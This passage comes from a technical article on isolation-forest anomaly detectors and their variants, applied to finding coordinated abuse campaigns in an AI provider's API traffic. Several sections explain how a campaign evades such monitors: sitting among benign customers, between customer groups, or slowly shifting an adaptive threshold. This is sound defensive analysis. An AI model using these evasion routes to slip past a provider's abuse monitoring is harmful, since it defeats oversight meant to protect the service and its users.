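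The clearest comparison for a single tight cluster is an artificial one by Szalai and Horváth, in which the isolation forest reached an AUC of 0.956, against 0.365 for LOF and 0.002 for a nearest-neighbour detector. An AUC of 0.002 means that the detector ranked nearly every anomaly as more normal than nearly every normal point, as happened with k = 3 in the twelve-account example. LOF considered ten neighbours, and it did well until the cluster had more than ten members, when its performance collapsed.

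These results seem to contradict the larger study, where LOF was no worse than the isolation forest on clustered anomalies. The number of neighbours probably explains part of the difference. In the 2013 version, Emmott and colleagues set this number to 3 percent of the data, while anomalies made up 1 percent or less of many of their data sets. A cluster that small could not fill an anomaly's list of neighbours, so it could not hide its members from LOF. If the later study used similar settings, its clusters were often too small to cause the collapse.

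The distance between the clusters and the normal data also differs from one benchmark to another. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026) says that evidence from a widely used benchmark, *ADBench* (2022), favours methods based on projections or variance for clustered anomalies, and nearest-neighbour methods for local ones. *ADBench* creates its clusters by fitting a statistical model to the normal data, multiplying the model's averages by five, and drawing anomalies from the result. The anomalies are therefore far from the normal points but just as spread out as those points are. In a campaign that copies the habits of a legitimate group of customers, the accounts would instead be packed closely together, with hardly any gap between them and the benign traffic.

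## Swamping: when legitimate traffic lies close to an attack

A legitimate account that behaves like an attacker's can make the attacker harder to detect, just as an accomplice would, because it lengthens the attacker's path in the isolation trees. The legitimate account also gets a high anomaly score.

### One benign neighbour

Take the nine accounts again, with the attacker's pause at 0 seconds and the eight benign accounts at 10 to 17 seconds. Now add a tenth account, unusual but legitimate, with a pause of 1 second. By the formula of Zheng and colleagues, the attacker's expected path length rises from 1.51 to

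1/1 + 9/10 + 1/11 + 1/12 + ... + 1/17 = 2.41

The newcomer's path length is 2.55. The shortest among the other benign accounts is 3.21, for the account at 17 seconds. Normalizing path lengths by c(10) = 3.86 gives anomaly scores of 0.65 for the attacker, 0.63 for the newcomer and 0.56 for the account at 17 seconds.

Before the newcomer arrived, any threshold between 0.55 and 0.75 caught the attacker without a false alarm. Now a threshold of 0.7 misses the attacker, and a threshold of 0.6 also flags the newcomer. Only a threshold between 0.632 and 0.648 separates them, and a provider without labels cannot find that range. In a forest of 100 trees, each score is typically off by nearly 0.01, so even a threshold at the midpoint would fail fairly often.

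The attacker does rank first, but only because about ten of 100 trees give it a shorter path than the other account. In those trees, the first cut between 0 and 10 seconds lands in the first tenth of that range, which separates the two accounts. In the rest, the first cut in that range separates the pair from everyone else, and one more cut splits the pair, so both accounts get the same path length.

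The margin shrinks steadily as the newcomer gets closer:

| Newcomer's pause in seconds | Attacker's score | Newcomer's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.002 |

With the newcomer at 0.1 seconds, the two path lengths are 2.50 and 2.51, the same as when the second account belonged to the operator, because the formula uses only the accounts' positions and not who owns them. Three honest customers at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 seconds would hide a lone attacker as well as three accomplices did. The attacker's path length would rise to 3.31, and the benign account at 17 would again be the most suspicious of the twelve.

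### Who the neighbours might be

Some honest customers' requests would lie close to those of a campaign. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own network, may ask a model for the same things as an intruder, such as code that scans for open ports, tries leaked passwords and avoids antivirus software. A team that compares models before buying one may send thousands of test questions by script and ask for the reasoning behind each answer, as a distillation campaign does. There seem to be no public figures on how close such pairs lie in a real request log.

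The penetration tester and the intruder differ mainly in whether the network's owner has given permission, which neither the prompts nor the request rate shows. How close the two lie in the data depends partly on which features the provider chooses. If it adds one that separates them, such as whether it has verified the customer as a security firm, they are no longer close together.

An attacker may also blend in with legitimate traffic deliberately. Zohrevand and Glässer describe a slow method in which the attacker first feeds the detector data that are slightly unusual but still within the accepted range. If the detector keeps updating its threshold, it gradually accepts more unusual data, until the real attack passes too. A provider that rebuilds its forest every week from recent traffic could be vulnerable to a similar attack.

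### Attacks between two groups of customers

The attacker in these examples is at the edge of the data. An attacker who slows down a script may instead end up between two groups of legitimate customers, for example by sending more requests than people who use a chat app but fewer than companies that process documents in bulk.

As noted earlier, isolating an attacker there takes a cut on each side. Suppose n₀ benign accounts are spaced one unit apart in two equal groups, and a lone attacker sits halfway between them, θ units from each. By the path-length formula, each side contributes about 1 + ln(n₀/2θ) cuts, so the attacker's path length is about

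2 + 2 ln(n₀/2θ)

A benign account at the outer edge has neighbours on one side only, and its path length is about ln(n₀) + 0.6. The logarithm therefore appears twice in the attacker's path length but only once in the benign account's. The two path lengths are equal when θ is about √n₀. With 100 benign accounts, the attacker must be about 11 units from each group to rank first. This distance rises to 102 units with 10,000 accounts and 1,019 units with a million.

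Zheng and colleagues prove the general version, in which the gap on each side must be larger than the order of

√(n₀κ)

where κ again measures how uneven the spacing is. For the nearest-neighbour detector, the required gap again depends only on k and the spacing. They conclude that isolation forests are less sensitive to central anomalies, although they need less tuning.

Under the theorem, a busier service has more trouble finding such attacks only if the groups spread out as they grow, because the formula measures the required gap in units of the spacing between accounts. If new customers fill in the existing range instead, the spacing shrinks faster than the required number of units grows. The required gap then falls from about 22 percent of a group's width with 100 accounts to 2 percent with 10,000 and 0.2 percent with a million.

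Like the theorem on clusters, this one assumes that every tree uses all the data. With the usual 256 rows per tree, the required gap does not depend on total traffic. If the sampled rows are evenly spaced, the gap is about 17 units, or 13 percent of a group's width.

Sampling creates a different problem because a lone attacker on a large service is in hardly any of the trees. In the earlier example, four benign accounts are at 0 to 3 seconds, four are at 23 to 26, and the attacker is at 13. If the trees include the attacker, its path length is 2.50 and it ranks first. If they don't, its path length is 2.97, the same as for the benign accounts at 3 and 23, and the accounts at 0 and 26 rank ahead of it with 2.82. Moving the two groups further apart would not help, because the path length at the inner edge of a group always exceeds that at the outer edge. With a single feature, an attacker between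 the groups can therefore never rank first if it is missing from the trees.

### False neighbours created by the cuts

When an isolation forest uses two or more features, an attacker can look normal even when no benign account is near it. Hariri and colleagues traced this to the direction of the cuts. Each cut uses one feature, so on a chart with two features every cut is a vertical or horizontal line. These lines are most frequent where the data are dense, but they also extend into empty parts of the chart.

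The clearest example from Hariri and colleagues has two clusters of normal points, centred on (0, 10) and (10, 0). If the first number is an account's request rate and the second its average prompt length, both on an arbitrary scale, then one group of customers sends a few long prompts and the other sends many short ones. An account at (10, 10) sends many long prompts, which nobody else does. But it shares its request rate with one group and its prompt length with the other, so the cuts that divide those groups also cross its empty corner. The forest therefore gives a low anomaly score to this corner and to the one at (0, 0). Hariri and colleagues call such regions "ghost" clusters.

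The same thing happens, more mildly, around a single round cluster centred on (0, 0). A point near (4, 0) is about as far from the centre as one at (3, 3), but many more cuts pass near it because its second feature is average. An account that is extreme in one respect and average in all others can therefore look more normal than one that is moderately odd in several.

Their remedy, the extended isolation forest, cuts along lines with random slopes. At each step the algorithm draws a random direction **n** and a random point **p** within the range of the data, and sends a row **x** to one side if

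(**x** − **p**) · **n** ≤ 0

and to the other side if not. With more than two features, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The low-scoring corners disappear. The table shows the results on artificial data, with 2,000 normal points for building the forest and 200 anomalies added for scoring. The last two columns give the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of real anomalies among the flagged points as the threshold loosens.

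| Normal data | AUC, standard | AUC, extended | Precision-recall, standard | Precision-recall, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.800 | 0.999 |
| Two clusters | 0.869 | 0.999 | 0.303 | 0.997 |
| Wavy band | 0.809 | 0.924 | 0.430 | 0.504 |

For two clusters, most of the entries on an analyst's list would be false alarms, judging by the precision-recall figure, despite a respectable AUC of 0.869. The improvement on real data was much smaller. The AUC rose from 0.714 to 0.778 on satellite images and from 0.888 to 0.915 on heart measurements, but only from 0.859 to 0.862 on mammograms.

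Sloping cuts are also sensitive to the units of each feature, unlike the cuts in a standard forest. A sloping cut adds features together, so a feature with a large range can dominate the rest unless the provider rescales the table first. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) describes a way to make cuts run more often parallel to a chosen axis, which makes unusual values along that axis harder to isolate. A provider could use this to reduce the influence of a feature that varies a lot among honest customers.

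### Rotated trees

Hariri and colleagues had also tried rotating the data by a random angle before building each tree, but they preferred sloping cuts, partly because it was unclear how to rotate data with many features. Monemizadeh and Kiani (2025) returned to the idea in *Detecting Anomalies Using Rotated Isolation Forest*. They fill a square matrix with random numbers, extract a rotation from it with a standard factorisation, and build an ordinary isolation tree on the rotated sample. Each tree still has false regions, but they point in a different direction in every tree, so they mostly average out.

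They also report that the extended forest has a false region between clusters. Their test used 2,000 normal points in two clusters and six anomalies, two in each empty corner and two in the middle. The standard forest had an AUC of 0.66, the extended forest 0.83 (0.88 in another passage) and the rotated forest at least 0.99. With only three anomalies, all in the middle, the standard forest found all three and the extended forest found two. An attacker whose traffic lies between two groups of customers may therefore be easier to find with the standard forest than with the extended one.

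These AUC values seem to come from yes-or-no flags rather than the full ranking, so they would depend on how many points each detector is set to flag. Calculated this way, a detector that flags two of six anomalies with hardly any false alarms gets about 0.66, and one that flags four gets about 0.83.

This matters most for the http attacks from the KDD Cup, where the best runs of the standard, extended and rotated forests reached AUCs of 0.902, 0.952 and 0.996. Monemizadeh and Kiani set the standard forest to flag 20 percent of the connections, the extended forest 10 percent and the rotated forest 5 percent. On these data, a detector that catches every attack gets an AUC of exactly 0.902 if it flags 20 percent of the connections and 0.952 if it flags 10 percent. The gap between the standard and extended forests therefore comes from the settings and isn't evidence that either ranks connections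 better. Szalai and Horváth used the full ranking and got an AUC of 1.000 for the standard forest.

The rotated forest also scored higher on nine data sets with 50 to 501 features, though often by a small margin. On one of them, which contains denial-of-service traffic and so is at least coordinated, all three forests scored only slightly better than chance, at 0.548, 0.558 and 0.567. This is weak evidence about detecting attacks, because Monemizadeh and Kiani list the attacks, which make up 53 percent of the data, as the normal class and the benign traffic as the anomalies.

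### Benchmarks that vary the closeness

To study closeness separately, Emmott and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled data to estimate the probability that a point is normal, and used this probability as the "point difficulty" of each anomaly. An anomaly was easy if the classifier gave it less than a 16 percent chance of being normal, medium up to 30 percent, hard up to 50 percent, and very hard above that. They then built test data sets from anomalies of a single difficulty level. To make the task demanding, they also looked for the classes that a classifier confused most often in collections with several classes, and made one normal and the other anomalous.

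All six detectors got worse as the difficulty rose. Very few interactions between detector and difficulty were statistically significant, so there was little sign that closeness hurt any detector less than the others. Over all settings, SCiForest, the variant designed for clustered anomalies near normal points, ranked in the top three on 13 of the 19 collections, compared with 17 for the standard forest.

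Emmott and colleagues doubted that the very hard anomalies resembled any real application. That doubt seems reasonable for broken sensors, which do not imitate working ones, but less so for API traffic, where an operator can copy the habits of real customers. Very hard anomalies are those that a classifier trained with labels scores as more likely normal than not, so an unsupervised detector with the same features has little chance of finding them.

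### False alarms that have nothing to do with closeness

The rarity of campaign accounts can by itself make most alarms false. Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, 50 of which belong to a campaign, and the detector flags 1 percent of benign accounts, or about 1,000. Even if it catches the whole campaign, only 50 of the 1,050 flagged accounts, or 4.8 percent, belong to it. If the detector catches half the campaign accounts, the share falls to 2.4 percent. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to catch every campaign account while flagging only 0.05 percent of benign ones.

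This applies to every detector, including a classifier trained on labelled attacks. The 1,000 benign accounts need not resemble the campaign. They may belong to customers running broken scripts, customers who use rare languages or companies that have just launched a product. The practical harm is the same whether or not they resemble it. Zohrevand and Glässer warn that too many unimportant alarms overwhelm administrators and make them more likely to ignore later ones.

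If the 50 campaign accounts score well above the 1,000 benign ones, the provider can raise the threshold and remove most of the false alarms without losing the campaign. But if 200 of the benign accounts belong to evaluation teams and have the same scores as the campaign, raising the threshold can remove only the other 800. The remaining list has 200 honest customers and 50 campaign accounts, so four out of five alarms are wrong. Any higher threshold loses the campaign along with the evaluation teams.

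A second check that wrongly confirms only 1 percent of the benign accounts on the list would cut 1,000 false alarms to ten, and 50 of the remaining 60 accounts would belong to the campaign. But a check that uses the same request rates and prompts would also flag the evaluation teams. To clear them, the provider needs information that the first table lacked, such as payment records or a conversation with the customer.

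## Repairs: smaller samples, different cuts and different scores

The original isolation forest builds each tree from a small random sample to reduce both masking and swamping. Later methods cut the data in different places or calculate the score differently. Most of these repairs can expose a campaign if its accounts lie apart from everyone else's and don't make up too much of the data.

### Fewer accounts per tree

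In the twelve-account example, four attackers with a pause of exactly 0 seconds ranked behind the benign accounts at 10 and 17 seconds when every tree used all the accounts.

If each tree is built from a random three of the twelve accounts and then used to score all twelve, the attackers now rank first. Averaged over all 220 possible samples, their path length is 1.46, compared with 1.55 for the benign account at 17 and 1.64 for the one at 10.

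The improvement comes from the 112 samples that contain exactly one attacker. In those trees the attackers have an average path length of 1.20, against 1.80 for the account at 17. Another 52 samples contain two or more attackers, which still mask each other. In the remaining 56, which contain no attackers, the attackers and the account at 17 have the same average path length because both lie at an edge of the data.

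However, the margin is small. In nearly every tree, the paths of the attackers and the account at 17 differ by one full cut, and either one can be longer, so we can learn little from a single tree. With 100 trees, the account at 17 ranks ahead of the attackers by chance in about one forest out of six. With 1,000 trees, this almost never happens.

Small samples also thin out a crowded border between an attack and benign traffic, but this can cause false alarms. If three of the four accounts at 0 belong to honest customers, the calculation is the same, and all four accounts move to the top of the list. The provider now catches the attacker but also gets three false alarms, because sampling makes neighbouring accounts easier to isolate whether or not they are honest.

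Liu (2008) reported that the isolation forest compared well in accuracy and speed with a distance-based detector, the local outlier factor and random forests. Liu, Ting and Zhou added a one-class support vector machine to the comparison in the 2012 version, *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection*. They wrote that subsampling makes the algorithm robust against both masking and swamping. The twelve accounts show how subsampling can do this, but also that its success depends on how many attackers end up in the same tree.

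### The campaign's share of the data

That number depends on the campaign's share of the table, not on its size. A campaign of 300 accounts is 0.03 percent of a service with a million accounts and 3 percent of one with 10,000. With the usual 256 rows per tree, the binomial formula gives these results:

| Campaign's share of rows | Average campaign rows per tree | Trees with two or more |
|---|---|---|
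| 0.05% | 0.13 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.26 | 2.8% |
| 0.5% | 1.3 | 37% |
| 1% | 2.6 | 73% |
| 5% | 12.8 | over 99.9% |

When coordinated accounts make up 0.05 percent of the data, a tree's sample rarely includes more than one of them, so masking is not a concern. At 5 percent, nearly every tree's sample includes more than one, and adding trees does not help because the new trees have the same problem.

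*PIDForest* tested this directly on 1,000 artificial points with ten features. In 970 of the points, each feature was randomly −1 or 1. The other 30 were identical, with a 0 in every feature. The measure was how many of these 30 were among the 50 highest-scoring points. The isolation forest caught the identical points when the samples were small but had more trouble as the samples grew. The 30 points are 3 percent of the data, so a sample of 20 contains 0.6 of them on average and a sample of 256 contains almost eight.

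A provider could use smaller samples to reduce masking. With 32 rows per tree, a campaign that makes up 1 percent of the data has two or more rows in only 4 percent of trees, but it has none in 72 percent. This is tolerable for a campaign at the edge of the data, because its accounts still get the short path of the outermost sampled account. If the campaign lies between two groups of customers, a tree with none of its rows doesn't help detect it.

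The provider can also lower the share by drawing the sample from a longer period. Suppose an operator sends 50,000 requests in one hour to a service that handles a million an hour. A forest built from that hour alone has about 13 of the operator's requests in each tree. If the provider samples from the whole day, the share falls from 5 percent to 0.2 percent, and only one tree in ten contains two or more of the operator's requests. This works against a short burst, but an operator who sends at a constant rate has the same share in every period.

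The best sample size depends on the data. In *Revisiting randomized choices in isolation forests*, Cortes (2021) compared trees built from samples of 256 rows with trees built from the full data, using a variant of the forest with guided cuts. On satellite measurements, where 32 percent of the rows are anomalies, the AUC was 0.84 with samples and 0.73 with the full data. On emails, 39 percent of them spam, the difference was small, at 0.73 against 0.71. On forest cover data, with 0.9 percent anomalies, the full data worked better. Cortes suggests 32 to 256 rows per tree for this variant, but adds that some data sets do better with far fewer or far more. A provider without labels could not tell which kind of data set it has.

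### Cuts that look for a gap

An isolation forest cuts at random, so it often wastes cuts inside a group. SCiForest, the variant that Liu, Ting and Zhou designed for clustered anomalies, chooses its cuts more carefully. At each step it combines a few features, usually two, with random weights, which gives every row a single number. It then finds the cut that leaves the least spread on either side. It tries about ten such combinations and keeps the one with the largest gain:

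gain = (σ_all − (σ_left + σ_right)/2) / σ_all

Here σ_all is the standard deviation of the numbers before the cut, and σ_left and σ_right are the standard deviations on each side of it.

In the version of the twelve accounts where the attackers pause for 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 seconds, a cut in the wide gap has a gain of 0.82, and no other cut has a gain above 0.64. Every tree built from all twelve accounts therefore separates the attackers with its first cut, while a standard tree does so only 57 percent of the time.

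The rule works this well only if the numbers form two separate peaks. Cortes points out that when they are evenly spread, the best cut by this formula removes a single point from one end. This happens next on both sides of the gap. If the algorithm chooses at random between two equally good ends, the expected path length is 2.75 for the outer attackers, 2.98 for the benign accounts at 10 and 17, and 3.75 for the inner attackers. This is better than the standard forest, which ranked the account at 17 first, but the two inner attackers still rank behind two benign accounts.

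Cortes changed one detail of the formula, weighting each side's spread by the number of points on that side:

gain = (σ_all − (n_left σ_left + n_right σ_right)/(n_left + n_right)) / σ_all

Removing a single point now achieves little, because nearly all the weight stays on the large remaining group. The best cut for evenly spread points is in the middle. The first cut among the twelve accounts still falls in the gap, but the later ones halve each group. Isolating each of the four attackers takes two more cuts and isolating each of the eight benign accounts takes three, so every attacker has a path length of 3 and every benign account has a path length of 4. With all twelve accounts in every tree, neither the standard forest nor SCiForest ranked every attacker ahead of every benign account.

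The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how far away a larger cluster must be to rank first. Suppose there are many evenly spaced benign accounts and a cluster of m attackers at a distance of g times the benign spacing. The cuts keep halving the benign accounts until the piece next to the cluster is about as long as the gap. The next cut separates the cluster, and it then takes log₂ m more cuts to isolate each attacker. By this estimate, the attackers rank first when g is more than about 2m. For 21 attackers that is a gap of 42 units, compared with the 514 units that a standard forest needed. However, the estimate assumes even spacing, which real customers don't have.

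### What guided cuts gained and lost

Cortes ran these methods on nine data sets, and the table shows the AUC for six of them. The column "standard, deeper" shows results for a standard forest with 200 trees instead of 100 and no height limit, the same settings Cortes used for the weighted formula.

| Data set (share of anomalies) | Standard | Standard, deeper | SCiForest | Weighted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
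| Satellite (32%) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Spam (39%) | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Thyroid disease (7%) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Handwritten digits, pen (2%) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Handwritten digits, scans (9%) | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Forest cover (0.9%) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The weighted formula did best on the first three, where Cortes describes the anomalies as clustered and the normal data as having several peaks. On the satellite data, nearly all of the improvement came from the better cuts. On the spam data, more than half came from the deeper trees and larger forest, which a provider could use without changing the cuts.

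The loss on the forest-cover data is larger than any of the gains, even though the anomalies there are also a single class and might seem to suit a method designed for clusters. Cortes attributes the difference to how locally a method works. Some methods rate points near a small peak as more anomalous than points near a large one, which helps on the satellite data and hurts on the forest-cover data. A small group of honest customers can form such a peak too, so on an AI service these methods would rate people with uncommon languages or specialised tasks as more anomalous.

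SCiForest does worse than chance on the spam data. This matters because Cortes expects fraud to resemble the spam data more than the forest-cover data. Cortes could not at first reproduce the accuracy originally reported for SCiForest, but came close after removing the height limit. Removing it raised the AUC on the thyroid data from 0.77 to 0.97 but lowered the AUC on the spam data further, to 0.42.

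Optimising the cuts further can also make detection worse. When the weighted formula chose the best cut across all features instead of within one random feature, the AUC on the spam data dropped from 0.73 to 0.44. Cortes therefore recommends choosing features at random and optimising only the position of the cut.

The extra computing time is modest. On the 286,048 rows of forest-cover data, the standard forest took 0.2 seconds, the weighted version 3.6 seconds and SCiForest without a height limit 11.3 seconds.

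### Stopping before a small group breaks up

A cluster gets long paths partly because the trees insist on breaking it up. The half-space trees in Ting's report to the US Air Force avoid some of this. Each cut halves the available space along a random feature, and the tree stops as soon as a region has 20 or fewer sampled points. The score of a point in a region with m sampled points after ℓ cuts is

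s = m × 2^ℓ

and low scores are suspicious. Each cut halves the region, so an evenly filled space would produce about the same score everywhere. A nearly empty region soon stops dividing and keeps a low score.

Ting and two colleagues tested the half-space score on 1,850 normal points and a separate cluster of 150 anomalies, which was up to ten times tighter than the normal data. The AUC stayed almost perfect. When they kept the same trees but scored points by local density, the AUC fell below 0.5 once the cluster was more than about three times as tight, so the difference came from the score alone. On an artificial data set with two clusters of anomalies, the half-space score had an AUC of 0.99, while scores based on density or nearest neighbours had AUCs close to 0.

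With the limit of 20 points, somebody again has to choose a number. In the first experiment the cluster was 7.5 percent of the data, so a sample of 256 contained 19 of its points on average. Suppose a campaign with identical rows puts 30 in a sample. Cuts can't separate identical rows, so the group never shrinks to 20. The tree continues to its maximum of 20 cuts and gives the campaign a score of 30 × 2²⁰, or about 31 million. A benign group of 20 rows that stops after four cuts scores 320, so the campaign would look like the most normal traffic on the service. If the limit were higher, it would take a larger campaign to cause this problem, but the tree would group more honest customers with attackers.

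### The emptiest box around a point

PIDForest replaces path length with a measure of how empty the region around a point is. It assumes that anomalies have short descriptions. In a table of all animals, "white" and "elephant" narrow the list to about fifty, while "white" and "rabbit" leave tens of millions. A small group of similar anomalies can still count as anomalous because the description does not have to single out one of them.

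For numerical features, a description is a box defined by a range of values for each feature. The sparsity of a box is its volume, as a share of the whole space, divided by the number of points inside. A point's score is the highest sparsity of any box that contains it. Since boxes can be any size, the user doesn't have to choose a number of neighbours in advance.

Calculating this exactly is impractical for large tables, so PIDForest approximates it with trees. Each tree uses about 100 rows and chooses cuts that separate sparse regions from dense ones as sharply as possible. A point's final score is the 75th percentile of its sparsity across the trees, so high values from a minority of trees are less easily diluted by the rest than they would be in an average.

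In the test with 30 identical points, PIDForest found them at every sample size. It was best or joint best on six of 12 real data sets, compared with three for the isolation forest. On the http data, where attacks repeat thousands of times and sampling already protects the isolation forest from masking, PIDForest had the lower AUC, at 0.986 against 1.000.

PIDForest helps most when the data has irrelevant features. After its inventors added 50 columns of random numbers to a mammography data set with six features, the isolation forest's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.72, while PIDForest's fell only from 0.84 to 0.83. PIDForest also did better on points between two groups of normal data, which the isolation forest tends to rate as normal. However, PIDForest trains more slowly, taking about five minutes on a laptop for half a million rows.

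The definition does not cure masking in every case. With a single feature, the twelve accounts cover a range of 17 seconds. For the attacker at 0, the emptiest box runs from 0 to just under 10 seconds and contains all four attackers, so its score is 10/17 divided by 4, or 0.15. For the benign account at 10, a box from just above 0.3 to just under 11 seconds contains no other account, so its score is 0.63. The gap between the attackers and this benign account makes both look suspicious, but the benign account more so.

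### Removing an account together with its accomplices

Random cut forests address masking most directly. *Robust Random Cut Forest Based Anomaly Detection On Streams* (Guha, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) scores an account by how much removing it would shorten the other accounts' paths in a tree, instead of by how quickly the tree isolates it. This score, called displacement, is the number of accounts on the other side of the cut that finally isolates the account. If the first cut separates one account from 1,000 others, removing that account makes the cut unnecessary and shortens all 1,000 paths by one cut, so its displacement is 1,000.

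This simple version fails when an attacker has accomplices. Suppose the first cut separates four attackers from 1,000 benign accounts. If the next cut separates one attacker from the other three, removing that attacker shortens only three paths. Guha and colleagues call the other three "colluders" and remove them as well. Removing all four shortens the paths of all 1,000 benign accounts, or 250 paths per attacker.

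The method can be used without knowing who the colluders are. kLabUM's *Measuring anomalies*, the documentation of a public implementation, describes a procedure that starts at the account and moves up the tree one cut at a time. At each cut, it divides the number of accounts on the other side by the number on the account's own side, and it keeps the largest ratio. The collusive displacement is the average of these maxima over all the trees. In the example, the ratio is 3/1 at the lower cut and 1,000/4 at the upper one. Because each branch is treated as a candidate group, the procedure in effect scores small groups with an isolation tree.

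The campaign's share still matters, but it acts differently. If a campaign makes up a share p of the sample and one cut separates it from the rest, the ratio is

(1 − p)/p

The ratio of normal rows to coordinated rows is 99 when coordinated rows make up 1 percent of the data, 19 at 5 percent and 2.3 at 30 percent. Sampling keeps this ratio roughly the same, whereas in a standard isolation forest more rows per tree increase masking. Guha and colleagues therefore recommend the largest sample that is practical for the provider.

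They also changed how the trees choose features, making the probability of cutting a feature proportional to its range. Their test had two clusters of 1,000 points each and ten anomalies halfway between them. Only one of the 30 features separated the three groups, and the other 29 contained slight random noise. In ten runs of a standard forest on the full data, between 48 and 430 other points scored at least as high as the best-ranked anomaly. Collusive displacement put the ten anomalies among the top 20 points most of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standard forest because it ran without subsampling.

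The new way of choosing features makes the result depend on units. In the earlier table, which has 1,000 embedding numbers and a request rate, a standard forest hardly ever cuts on the request rate. If each embedding number has a range of 0.2 and the request rate ranges up to 10,000 an hour, a random cut forest cuts on the request rate 98 percent of the time, which makes the prompts almost irrelevant. If the provider records requests per second instead, the range shrinks to 2.8 and the probability to 1.4 percent, so the request rate becomes almost irrelevant.

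Another advantage is that the forest can insert an account from outside the sample into each tree, score it and remove it without rebuilding the tree. With a single feature, an attacker between two groups of customers can rank first only if the trees contain it, which insertion ensures. However, Guha and colleagues found that inserting points and scoring them by path length seemed to produce more false alarms, which is one reason they prefer displacement.

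The main test of the random cut forest on real data used New York taxi rides, with each point covering the previous 24 hours in half-hour steps. Neighbouring points share almost all their data, so an unusual day produces a run of nearly identical points. With 256 points per tree, 87 percent of the random cut forest's alarms were correct, compared with 42 percent for the standard forest, and it caught 44 percent of the anomalous points instead of 37 percent. It took about 7 hours on average to raise an alarm, compared with 11 for the standard forest. The test looked for events such as holidays, which involve no attempt to avoid detection, so it gives little evidence about how well the method would detect an operator who is trying to hide.

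Cortes's comparison is less favourable. The random cut forest with collusive displacement had an AUC of only 0.58 on the spam data and 0.71 on the satellite data, but 0.90 on the forest-cover data, ahead of the standard forest's 0.85. The formula may explain these differences, because anomalies that make up 39 percent of the data can have a ratio of only about 1.5, even if one cut separates all of them, while a share of 0.9 percent allows a ratio of 110. When Cortes used a version that scores by path length instead, the AUC rose to 0.73 on the spam data and fell to 0.73 on the forest-cover data. Different programmers wrote the two versions, so the score may not explain the whole difference.

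On the forest-cover data, collusive displacement took 77 seconds, about 350 times as long as the standard forest. Much of the difference is probably due to the implementation being written entirely in Python.

Like guided cuts, this score cannot distinguish an honest group from a coordinated campaign. Two hundred customers who share an unusual task have the same ratio as a campaign of 200 accounts.

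### When the cluster is inside benign traffic

All of these methods need some empty space around the campaign. Suppose the four attackers slow their scripts to a pause of 13.5 seconds, in the middle of the eight benign accounts, which pause for 10 to 17 seconds. In a standard forest with all twelve accounts in each tree, the attackers have an expected path length of 6.87, the longest of any account, while the benign accounts at the ends have 2.61. The extended and rotated forests change only the direction of the cuts, which makes no difference with a single feature.

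The guided cuts do no better. SCiForest removes the benign accounts from the ends one by one and reaches the attackers last, with a path length of about 10. Under Cortes's weighted formula, the attackers have a path length of 6, and no benign account has a path length above 4. The emptiest box around an attacker has a sparsity of 0.10, which is lower than the sparsity of the emptiest box around any benign account.

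Collusive displacement fails because a cut on one side of the cluster leaves it attached to the benign accounts on the other side. By the time a second cut separates the four attackers, at most four benign accounts are left to displace, so the attackers' ratio never exceeds 1, while a benign account at either end can reach a ratio of 11.

Smaller samples can't help either, since even the only attacker in a tree is still surrounded by benign accounts. In each case, the additional accounts at 13.5 seconds make such a pause look normal. A search for repeated values instead of isolated ones would pick out the four accounts with exactly the same pause, because the benign accounts are a full second apart.

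## Monitors that look for groups of accounts

The four accounts with a pause of 13.5 seconds are suspicious only as a group. Whether a detector can use this depends on what it scores, which can be a request, an account, a group of accounts or all the traffic in a week.

### What gets the score

The survey *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2019) illustrates the difference with a list of credit card transactions. A restaurant bill of $1,127.80 stands out by itself, while five $75 purchases at a Mobil Mart look like fraud only when taken together. Each repetition makes the $75 purchases look more normal if a detector compares single purchases with one another, but it can add to the suspicion if the detector scores the card's whole history.

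Scoring accounts together can make a campaign much easier to detect. Suppose 10 percent of ordinary requests to a model are about mathematics, and each of 50 campaign accounts sends 30 requests a week, six of them about mathematics. An ordinary account that sends 30 requests sends an average of three about mathematics, with a standard deviation of 1.6, so each campaign account is only 1.8 standard deviations above the average. About 7 percent of ordinary accounts send six or more. But together the campaign accounts send 300 mathematics requests out of 1,500, compared with an average of 150 for the same number of ordinary requests. The standard deviation for 1,500 requests is 11.6, so the group is 12.9 standard deviations above the average.

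The provider doesn't know which 50 accounts' requests to add up. It could add up everybody's, but the excess stands out less as benign traffic grows. On a service with 1,000 such accounts, the 150 extra requests amount to 2.9 standard deviations, and with 10,000 accounts they amount to 0.9. The provider also can't try every possible group, since 1,000 accounts contain about 10⁸⁵ groups of 50.

If the provider already has the groups, isolation methods can score them. Ting, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Isolation Distributional Kernel*, turn each group into a single point and then look for unusual points. They start with a similarity between two data points. They draw a small random sample of the data, put a sphere around each sampled point that reaches to its nearest neighbour in the sample, and repeat this many times. The similarity κ(x, y) is the share of repetitions in which x and y fall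 into the same sphere. The similarity of two groups X and Y is the average over all pairs:

K(X, Y) = 1/(|X| |Y|) × Σ κ(x, y)

where |X| and |Y| are the sizes of the groups. A second round of the same procedure, with groups in place of data points, finds the groups that resemble the others least. Cao and colleagues note that any detector for single points can do this second step, so an isolation forest could too.

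Such a method can catch a group whose members are all normal but come in unusual proportions. *One-Class Support Measure Machines for Group Anomaly Detection* (2013) proposes another group detector. The paper's experiments include 47 normal groups of about 300 points each, and anomalous groups that draw their points from the same normal sources in different proportions.

However, Ting and colleagues assume that anomalous groups are far fewer than normal ones, so masking can recur at the group level. If a provider treats each account as a group of requests, a campaign with 300 similar accounts becomes 300 similar points. To avoid this, the provider would have to put the campaign's accounts into one group from the start, which is difficult because the operator tries to hide that they belong together.

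### Comparing a window of traffic with benign traffic

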